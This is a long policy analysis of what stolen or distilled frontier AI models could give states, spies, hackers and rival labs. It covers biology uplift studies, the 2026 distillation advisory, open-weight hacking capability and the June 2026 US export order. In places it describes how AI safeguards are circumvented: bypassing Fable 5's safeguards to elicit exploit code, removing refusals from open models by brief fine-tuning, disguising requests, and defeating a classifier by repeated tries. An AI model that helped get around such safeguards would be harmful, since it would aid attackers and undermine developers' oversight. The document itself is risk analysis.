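The best public evidence on whether models help people with dangerous work comes from biology. Many of the fears about small groups also concern biology, because a laboratory costs far less than a nuclear industry. Two studies from February 2026 compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, and their results differed greatly.

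*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that can be solved at a computer. Participants had plenty of time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Results from experts who had only the internet were available for four of the sets, and novices with models did better than the experts on three of them.

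The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), was a randomized trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Over eight weeks, the researchers held 39 four-hour sessions in which participants attempted five tasks that together represented a longer procedure. About four people with models completed the procedure (5.2 percent), compared with about five without (6.6 percent).

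So few people finished that the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit. Suppose a novice has a 50 percent chance of succeeding at each of five tasks. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. If a model raised the chance at each task to 60 percent, the chance of completing all five would be about 8 percent. With 76 people in each group, roughly two would finish without the model and six with it, a difference that could easily be due to luck.

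The results for single tasks are therefore more informative. The researchers estimated that a novice with a model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design. The researchers registered their plan before the trial began.

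The most natural explanation for the gap between the studies is that a model can supply knowledge but not practice. A person who has read a perfect description of a laboratory technique can still do it badly, and may not notice. The studies also used different tasks and measures of success, which may also contribute to the gap. In the first study, models working alone often did better than the novices they were supposed to help, so the novices were not getting everything the models could offer. A more skilled user, or a model that needs less prompting, might close part of the gap.

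AI companies have released much better models since these studies, so the 1.4 in particular should not be taken as an estimate of how much a model stolen today would help a novice.

Chips would hardly limit help of this kind. Even if the 76 or so people with models in the laboratory trial had each asked 20 questions a day, together they would have used less than a third of a server at DeepSeek's efficiency. A small group would struggle to get the weights and enough servers to hold the model, not to generate enough tokens.

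Neither study compared experts with and without a model, which is the comparison that matters most for a state's weapons laboratory. The public evidence on that comparison is mostly anecdotal. Grider told Vox that he was surprised how quickly people came to depend on the model. But people can depend on a tool that saves them an hour a day even if it doesn't change what they can build.

### Factories, materials and tests

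People disagree about whether expert advice is what most would-be weapons builders lack. Williams wrote that nobody can simply tell an AI to design a nuclear weapon and "expect to get anything useful out of it". Part of his reasoning is that the laboratories' version has specially configured guardrails and its outputs stay on classified computers, but neither protection would apply to a stolen copy.

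The history that Vox recounts gives a stronger reason for doubt. Most of the Manhattan Project was the industrial effort to produce uranium and plutonium at Oak Ridge and Hanford, rather than the physicists' work at Los Alamos. The physicist Niels Bohr had thought that the United States could not build a bomb without turning the whole country into a factory, and when he visited Los Alamos he felt that it had done just that. In the project's early years, people did its computations with desk calculators. If materials and factories are the main constraint, better advice to the designers will not bring the weapon much closer.

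A simple model shows when this is true. Suppose a state can work on the design while it builds its factories and produces the material:

years to a weapon = the longer of (materials, design) + production and testing

The same model could be valuable to one laboratory and nearly useless to another. In an invented example, a new program needs ten years for materials, four for design and three for production and testing. It designs the weapon while it obtains the materials, so it will have a weapon in 13 years. If advice from a model halves the design time, the program will still take 13 years, because it will still be waiting for the materials. An established program that already has the materials needs seven years for a new weapon, and the same advice reduces this to five.

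Those who think expertise is the scarce input can reply that factories need experts too. Engineers have to plan them, get them working and diagnose breakdowns, and a model could advise on all of that. If its advice cut the time for materials from ten years to eight, the new program would finish in 11 years instead of 13. Zhang's results give this view some support because they show novices doing computer-based work that only trained people could do before. The laboratory trial suggests that advice helps less with physical work. Nobody has published a comparable test with engineers building a plant.

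Advice can't replace missing materials, so governments monitor the trade in them. Large factories are also hard to hide during the long time they take to build, so inspectors and foreign intelligence services have a chance to notice them, but they would see few signs of a model running on three servers in an office.

Advice does not replace tests. Aires Tide is a test device, and its designers still had to drop it from a balloon to find out how it flew. An established program can often check an answer against old data or a simulation before paying for a real experiment. This may be why experienced scientists get so much out of a model that makes mistakes. A commenter on van der Weij's LessWrong post about the Los Alamos deployment worried about o3's tendency to bluff and hoped that the laboratory had used it only for tasks whose results people could verify.

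Engineers in a new state weapons program can follow good advice, and because they lack experience, they have more to learn from a model than the staff of Los Alamos do. But they also have fewer test results, weaker simulations and fewer senior colleagues to help them catch a wrong answer. If they acted on a mistake that the model stated confidently, they could lose months of work in a factory.

Relying on a model could also make it harder to gain that experience. Earl Lawrence, chief scientist at the Los Alamos AI office, told Vox that laboratories need to be "intentional about how we train the next generation of scientists", because AI is taking over the routine work that young researchers used to learn from. Los Alamos can draw on older scientists while it works out how to do this. A new program that used a stolen model in place of experienced staff might get a first design sooner but have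 nobody who could tell why the design failed a test.

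## Studying and copying the model: the distillation campaigns

A foreign AI laboratory might also want stolen weights to learn how a competitor built its model and to improve its own. With a small fleet, its researchers could examine the model or collect its answers as training material. They could also use the model to build a successor, but that takes far more chips.

### What the weights show

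A file of weights is a collection of large tables of numbers. The number and dimensions of the tables show how many layers the model has, how wide they are and how many experts each contains. An engineer who had DeepSeek's V3 but no documentation could work out that it has 61 layers, most of them with 256 experts. Each token passes through only eight of those experts. That number is a software setting and isn't in the tables, but the engineer could try a few values and see which gave sensible text.

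Customers of a hosted model learn very little of this. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), mentions that researchers recovered one table from OpenAI's models by sending ordinary queries. That table, which turns the result of the model's calculations into a score for each possible next token, is a small part of the model.

A laboratory with the weights can also question the model in private as often as it likes. Suppose 20 researchers each put 10,000 test questions a day to a model like Kimi K3, which reads 500 tokens and writes 500 for each. That comes to 100 million tokens read and 100 million written. At the efficiency of DeepSeek's service, this takes

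100/990 + 100/455 ≈ 0.32 servers

At the efficiency of Lambda's small test, it takes about eight. The researchers could also record the model's intermediate calculations, or change some of the weights and see how its behavior differs. Private study might also reveal weaknesses in the systems the developer still runs for customers.

### What the weights leave out

Much of what made the model good is not in the weights file. V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, about 59 terabytes of text at four bytes per token, and its 0.67 terabytes of weights are far too small to contain all of it. A model can repeat some passages it has memorized, but these don't show what else the developer used or what it threw away.

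A laboratory also learns a lot from training runs that fail, but its records of them are on researchers' computers and in shared documents, not in the weights from the run that worked. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that abandoned code and experimental versions may contain sensitive methods.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Stealing a model's weights reveals some of these insights and gives the thief a model to use immediately. A thief who steals the insights instead can apply them to one new model after another, given enough computing power, data and engineers.

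In one of the report's hypothetical examples, a laboratory has a training recipe that reaches a given level of ability with much less computation. One of its researchers needs to know how the savings depend on the mix of training data. The finished weights are only one product of the recipe, so a thief who had them could not tell from them what a different mix would have produced.

From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which is a factor of 2^(12/8), or 2.8, per year. A thief whose methods are a year behind the victim's would therefore need roughly 2.8 times as much computation as the victim to match the victim's next model. Having the current weights would not by itself close that gap.

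The thief might also steal the methods, because they are much easier to carry than the weights. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) compares one kilobyte of important secrets with two terabytes of weights. The weights are two billion times larger, although the forecast puts the difference at about a millionfold. It also estimates that around 1,000 employees of a leading American company could probably reproduce such secrets from memory.

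### The September 2026 advisory

The best public evidence on copying comes from distillation through hosted services, which means training one model on another's answers. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted "billions of tokens" over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

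The agencies say that distillation greatly shortened the companies' development times and reduced their training costs, and they call it the core of the companies' strategy, not a supplement. Moonshot AI, for example, is said to have used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The agencies also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek's paper had said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

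Some details in the advisory look careless. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* counts 18 American models that Moonshot AI allegedly distilled. The agencies' list includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, which are the same Google model, and GPT-oss-20b, which is an open-weight model.

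The companies that ran the models support the main accusation, though they compete with the accused. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Anthropic said it had traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek.

Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, called the accusations unfounded and said that China's AI came from technological self-reliance. China's commerce ministry also called them groundless, but it defended distillation as a common practice and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

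Distillation is common, and the American agencies acknowledge that it can be legitimate, but that doesn't answer the charge that these companies evaded bans and broke the terms of use. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, observed that the foreign ministry had not addressed any of the allegations about particular companies. As far as was publicly known at the time, neither had the companies.

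### The campaigns in server-days

A single server running V3 in DeepSeek's service could write 1.28 billion tokens a day. A server running a model like K3 would write about 455 million a day, or five billion in 11 days. If the agencies' "billions" means single-digit billions, one or two servers could write as many tokens in a few weeks as six companies collected in almost two years.

The real volume was probably much larger, judging by Anthropic's counts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 accounts that Anthropic considered fraudulent. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), Anthropic's September report attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone in three months.

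Billions of tokens over millions of exchanges works out at roughly a thousand tokens per exchange. Suppose the model writes 1,000 tokens in each exchange and reads 4,000, the same ratio as in Lambda's test. For a model like K3 at DeepSeek's efficiency, a million exchanges would then take

4,000/990 + 1,000/455 ≈ 6.2 server-days

The table applies this to Anthropic's counts.

| Company and period | Exchanges | Server-days at DeepSeek's efficiency | Server-days at Lambda's efficiency |
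|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, reported in February | 150,000 | 0.9 | 12 |
| Moonshot AI, reported in February | 3.4 million | 21 | 260 |
| MiniMax, reported in February | 13 million | 81 | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 75 | 940 |
| Moonshot AI, May to July | 23 million | 140 | 1,800 |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 940 | 12,000 |

At DeepSeek's efficiency, ten servers could produce as many answers as any of these campaigns collected, except Alibaba's, in about two weeks or less. Matching Alibaba's would take them 94 days, almost exactly as long as the three months Alibaba spent collecting its answers. Google reported a far smaller case, which involved 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. One server could answer that many in less than a day.

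At Lambda's efficiency, ten servers would need more than three years to match Alibaba. But generating training data suits a small fleet unusually well. Nobody is waiting for the answers, so the operator can process as many requests at once as memory allows and let each take hours. Two or three dozen servers working together should therefore get much closer to DeepSeek's efficiency than to Lambda's.

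The length of the exchanges matters more. If each one were ten times as long, with a lot of reasoning, matching Alibaba would take 9,400 server-days even at DeepSeek's efficiency, or about 260 days on three dozen servers. The shortage of chips would hold back a thief who wanted that much data, but not one satisfied with as much as MiniMax collected.

### What a distiller can't get

A laboratory that distills a hosted model has to keep finding accounts, often through resellers, and the developer may notice. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Someone who stole a model would not need accounts to use it, but would not automatically get access to the developer's next model.

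Developers can also subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers to make them less useful, as the three US agencies recommended. In October, Anthropic said early results showed that its safeguards left distillers with 90 to 99 percent less data, according to EconoTimes. These safeguards don't affect a copy on the thief's own servers.

Distillers particularly want a model's reasoning, because it shows a student model how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. A thief could simply record the reasoning as the stolen model produced it.

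The thief could also record how likely the model thought each possible word was. Before a model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has more than 100,000. A hosted service normally sends the customer only the token it picked, or at most a few alternatives. With the weights, a laboratory can see all the probabilities and train a student model to match them by minimizing

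loss = −Σ pᵢ × ln qᵢ

where pᵢ is the stolen model's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's. A distiller who sees only the chosen token has to treat it as if its probability were 100 percent.

Suppose the stolen model gives one word a 1 percent chance of coming next. A thief can read this number after running the model once. A distiller would need about 9,900 replies to the same prompt to estimate it from samples with a typical error of a tenth of its value. The thief's practical advantage is much smaller than this suggests, because a student model learns from many different texts and doesn't need every probability to be exact. Comparing the student's probabilities with the stolen model's is also simple only if both models divide text into the same tokens, which a competitor's existing model may not do.

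Distillation gives an imperfect copy. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that a White House memorandum from April 2026 said foreign developers could not reproduce the full abilities of American models this way. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who wrote the memorandum, also said such models appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. A thief who has the original model can use it without distilling it.

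The thief may still want a smaller model that can do some of the same work. If the stolen model uses 400 billion parameters per token and the smaller one uses 37 billion, each server can handle about 11 times as many requests when running the smaller model. A laboratory could use a small fleet of servers to generate training data with the stolen model, then use the smaller model for bulk work. Chip controls would still limit that bulk work, but the limit would be about 11 times higher.

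One disadvantage of theft compared with distillation is that a thief has to supply the chips. The distillers' answers came from chips that Anthropic and its cloud providers paid for. Anthropic argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips and that this strengthens the case for export controls. Judging by the table, that argument seems weak for producing the answers, except in the largest campaigns, but it is stronger for training a new model on them.

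### Training a successor

DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million gives an idea of how many chips training requires. The company assumed a price of $2 per chip-hour, so the figure represents 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 14,600 server-days. Ten servers would take four years. The figure covers only one training run of a model from December 2024 and excludes the experiments that came before it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

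Improving an existing model takes much less. V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training it on another 10 billion from a stolen model's answers would take about 10 server-days at the same rate. Training needs several times as much memory as running the model, but some methods reduce this by adjusting only a small number of weights. A laboratory that already has a good model could therefore use a few dozen servers to train it to reproduce some of the stolen model's abilities, but would need far more to train a new, larger model.

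Two of the companies that the US agencies accused of distillation now face this problem. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in late November that Z.AI had missed its planned release date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One of its anonymous sources said that the delay was partly due to better safeguards against distillation, and that the new US rule on remote access to chips could push the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot AI expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

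A theft would let Z.AI generate as many of the stolen model's answers as its servers could handle, but the company would still lack the chips to train a model with 3 trillion parameters. Z.AI has released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. It says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is true, a company short of chips can get some of the benefit of a larger model without training one.

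A laboratory might also use the stolen model as a research workforce, with many copies designing and testing its successor. The best-known description of this is AI 2027, a fictional scenario published in April 2025, in which China steals the weights of Agent-2, the most advanced American model, in early 2027. According to Dean's *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, China has by then begun to merge its AI companies into a single national project. By December 2027 in the scenario, the leading American company's best model can make AI research 1,000 times faster.

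The theft in the story is an informed guess. Dean based several of the forecasts partly on anonymous polls at AI security workshops, where participants largely agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030.

If a laboratory ran 1,000 agents around the clock on a model like K3, each writing 21 tokens per second, they would write 1.8 billion tokens a day. At DeepSeek's efficiency, this would take only about four servers, not counting the computing needed to process what the agents read. But if each agent also had constant use of four servers for experiments, as METR's agents did when they tried to speed up the training of a small model, the laboratory would need another 4,000 servers, or 32,000 chips. The agents could share servers or choose their experiments more carefully, but even a tenth of that number is 400 servers, and experiments on frontier models are much larger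 than METR's.

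## Getting the same help without theft: open models and resold access

Someone who needs only a few running copies may not have to steal a model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and resellers offer illicit access to the hosted ones. A theft is therefore worth less than the stolen model itself:

added benefit = benefit of the stolen model − benefit of the best alternative

Suppose a spy service rates a stolen model's translations at 100 points and an open-weight model's at 97. The theft adds 3 points, however much the service depends on translation. If the service rates the stolen model at 100 for breaking into a ministry and the open-weight model at 20, the theft adds 80. These scores are invented, but some evidence exists on how large the real differences are.

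### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its hacking score

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights have been public since November 4, 2026, was the best open-weight model in early December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives it 337 points on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best model on public sale, and 323 for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. In October, K3.1 Pro scored 55 on another of the firm's indexes, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

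Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks. The company removed cyberattack material from the training to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Kimi K3 scored only 33 percent, so K3.1 Pro is far better at hacking even without that material, presumably because hacking uses many of the same skills as other programming.

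Refusals offer little protection in an open-weight model. Kimi K3 helped British and American government testers develop exploits and plan attacks without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Users can also remove refusals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding by Britain's AISI that a few dozen training examples can remove them in minutes. Adding a skill that the developer left out is harder, because the user has to find the relevant material and train the model on it.

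### How many months behind

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days between its release and that of the first publicly sold proprietary model that scored at least as high. K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old when Moonshot AI published K3.1 Pro's weights. The lag then grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so by December 3 it was 93 days. Several earlier open-weight models were two to six months behind at release.

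Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses a different measure, the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, counted in hours of human work. It puts the lag at about 4.4 months. Since the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, they can handle tasks

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long as open-weight models can. When the best closed model manages 12-hour tasks, the best open one manages tasks of about seven hours. Mozilla concludes that either kind will do for tasks under eight hours.

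Open-weight models seem to be further behind in hacking. In October, before the K3.1 Pro weights came out, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months. AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, reported that the gap had broadly held. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, in three new simulated attacks.

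These figures compare models that people can already use. As Raschka notes, the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so a thief inside a laboratory's network might find a model more than a few months ahead of open ones.

Chip controls could also lengthen the lag. Moonshot AI expects to need a year or more between major models if it loses its overseas computing power. If its next one came a year after K3.1 Pro and nobody else released a better open-weight model in the meantime, the lag would reach 64 + 365 = 429 days, or about 14 months. The controls would then make stealing a model more worthwhile, because the free alternative would be worse.

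### Translation, known flaws and unknown flaws

If an open-weight model already translates a minister's emails well enough, a spy service loses very little by using it, even if it is three months behind the best models. None of the surveillance operations that Anthropic caught used its strongest models. Moonshot AI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, closely reading the communications of about 500 people would cost $450 a day, based on 100 million input tokens and 25 million output tokens. A service that didn't want Moonshot AI to see those communications could run the model itself.

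Open-weight models can also exploit some flaws that developers have already fixed. Lee reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the fixes, at about $1,000 each. The attacker has to act before the update reaches users, so a better model is useful only if the open one is too slow or fails.

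An attacker who wants to use unknown flaws also has to find them before anyone else does. If defenders have the best model for six months before an equally good open-weight model appears, they can use that time to find and fix the flaws the open model would have found. Mozilla has done this with Firefox, so an attacker who searched the browser with the later model would have to find other flaws. The delay protects much other open-source software far less, because maintainers patch it so slowly that the attacker would still find most of the same flaws.

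Open-weight models are also weaker at this kind of work than at routine hacking. Lawfare cites an evaluation of Kimi 2.5, released in January 2026, that found it competitive on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws than American models released one or two months earlier. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 could not do the hardest exploits in a Carnegie Mellon University test.

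The difference also matters when an attacker gets only one chance. TechInformed reports that in AISI's 32-step simulated attack, the leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, compared with 17 for Kimi K3. These averages understate the gap, because the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. If attacks on a live network succeeded as often as each model finished the simulation, a single attempt would have about a 10 percent chance of success with K3 and 60 or 70 percent with a stolen copy of one of the best models.

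K3.1 Pro has probably closed some of that gap, but the leading models have improved too. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest simulation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have solved Zero Energy, which KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* describes as the hardest simulation AISI has built. The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and urged organizations to expose less of their systems to the internet.

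### What the National Cyber Security Centre saw in November

Many attackers already manage without a stolen model. On November 24, in NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the agency reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs direct an AI model through the steps of an attack, and security staff originally used them to test their own defenses. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC's explanation that attackers can combine the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API is the connection through which other software uses a hosted model.)

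Attackers reportedly used the most prominent framework, Artex, to breach the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

The NCSC found that the attackers worked faster, searched more thoroughly and spent less than people without such tools. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the frameworks make so much noise on a network that they are easy to detect, at least for now. The agency thought good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

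A stolen frontier model would add little to attacks like these, because finding a forgotten password or an unprotected server doesn't take the best model. The NCSC's account is much weaker evidence about elite units, which try to avoid detection. Martin also doesn't separate the effects of open models from those of resold access, so it is hard to tell which contributed more.

A reseller can read everything the customer sends and could pass off a cheap model as an expensive one. The model's developer may also notice the activity and close the account. Still, the Chinese companies accused of distillation kept enough accounts open to collect millions of answers, so a customer who can tolerate interruptions may get a lot of use out of a hosted model.

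The developer's safeguards are a bigger problem for a hacker. The safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked every hacking task that testers tried as ordinary customers. Disguising the requests might work better, as it did for the spies who used Claude in 2025, but it takes effort, and Anthropic eventually caught those spies.

### The three routes compared

| | Stolen frontier model | Open-weight model | Resold access or false accounts |
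|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The best there is, possibly unreleased, but out of date within months | About three months behind in general and four to seven in hacking | The best models on public sale, including new ones |
| Secrecy | High, if nobody notices the theft | High on the user's own servers | Low, since the developer and reseller can see the requests |
| Safeguards | Removable | Removable, and sometimes weak to begin with | In force, though users sometimes get around them |
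| Reliability | No instructions and no help with faults | Published instructions and fixes shared by other users | The account may close at any time |
| Chips needed | Three H200 servers if it is the size of K3.1 Pro | Three H200 servers for K3.1 Pro | None |

A stolen model needs the same servers as an open-weight model of the same size, so chip controls that kept an agency from running a stolen model as large as K3.1 Pro would also keep it from running K3.1 Pro. The controls don't directly affect someone who buys access, because the chips belong to the developer or its cloud provider.

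An open-weight model on the user's own servers offers nearly the same secrecy as a stolen one. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched. Gomes argues that policies restricting access to models may also push users toward places where nobody supervises them. The NCSC's mention of illegal resellers fits that argument, but it does not show that restrictions caused the rise in attacks.

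### What only a thief can get

Theft offers two things that the alternatives don't: a model the developer has not released, and the ability of the leading models without the developer's monitoring. Open-weight models also avoid that monitoring, but they are some months behind the leading models, which are otherwise available only through hosted services that the developer monitors.

Both advantages wear off as open-weight models catch up. Roughly,

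months of advantage = months stolen before release + lag of open models − months to get the stolen model running

At Los Alamos, it took about three months to get OpenAI's model running on a classified network, even with the company's help. If a thief took as long to set up a model already on sale, a general lead of three months over open models would be gone before the thief could use the model. If open models lag by six months in hacking, the thief would still have a three-month advantage there. If the thief had stolen the model four months before its release, the advantage in hacking would last seven months. A thief with good engineers might need only a few weeks to set the model up, which would extend the advantage by two months or more in each case.

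Stealing a model adds little to translation and most intelligence analysis, and an agency could spend the effort on getting better data instead. Theft probably also adds little to the advice a weapons laboratory gets, because the work takes years and the laboratory can switch to a better open-weight model whenever one comes out. Theft could become more useful if developers of open-weight models removed material about weapons from training more thoroughly than Moonshot AI removed material about cyberattacks.

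There is hardly any substitute for theft when the aim is to study the model itself. The weights of K3.1 Pro show how Moonshot AI designed its model, but not how Anthropic or OpenAI designed theirs. Distillation gives a competitor the model's answers but not its internal workings.

Elite cyber operations have the most to gain from a theft, especially of an unreleased model. A three-month lead is a long time for a unit whose model can write an exploit in an hour, and the unit may still have access to the networks it broke into after that lead is gone. If it steals the model before the developer has shared it with defenders, it can also start searching for flaws before they do. For example, a thief who had taken Mythos Preview a month before Project Glasswing began would have had a month's head start in looking for flaws in the partners' products.

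## Controlling the model instead of the chips: the June 2026 US order

A government worried about what a few people could do with a frontier model can restrict access to the model itself. The United States tried this for 18 days in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive work. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that the government had helped test Fable 5 and, according to a person close to the company, had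 approved its release.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

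Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, he did not explain what those users could do with them.

Anthropic and the administration describe what triggered the order differently. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the administration said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's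 more advanced model.

Anthropic has an interest in playing this down, but its account is specific. It reported that every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company outside Lutnick's authority. The government also lifted the controls after Anthropic blocked this one technique, which makes more sense if the technique was as narrow as Anthropic said.

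The fix was a new classifier, a small separate AI system that checks what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless programming work than before.

Blocking 99 percent of attempts would be poor protection by itself. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, so it can notice a customer who tries the same method 100 times and close the account. Anthropic runs both the classifier and this monitoring on its side.

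On June 26, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of approved organizations and for Anthropic's foreign employees, but left Fable 5 restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A June 30 letter lifted the remaining restrictions, stating that a license was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future ones and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the license requirement, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026).

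### A control with no minimum size

The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips applies only above a threshold of at least 572 chips in the H200's class. The June order had no threshold, so giving even one foreign user access to the model without a license would have broken it.

Controlling the model fits the worry behind the order. A hacker who uses Fable 5 from abroad needs no AI chips, so chip export controls don't stop them.

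The same worry extends beyond hacking. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers plain questions. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled military technical data in at least one category. Nobody checked the information by building anything from it, so the tests are better evidence of a legal problem than of a military one.

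The order was a poor fit for the law. It took the form of an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly about chip sales to China, but never one this broad. Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence users and on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the interim controls power.

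Members of Congress asked the Commerce Department whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that goes with that power (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

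A deeper difficulty is that someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights, design or source code, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic has exported the model to that person. Giving a foreigner access to the weights probably would count as an export, according to the Harvard Law Review. The legal case for controlling weights is therefore stronger than the case for controlling hosted access, but a license requirement won't stop someone from stealing the weights.

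### The precedents of encryption and spyware

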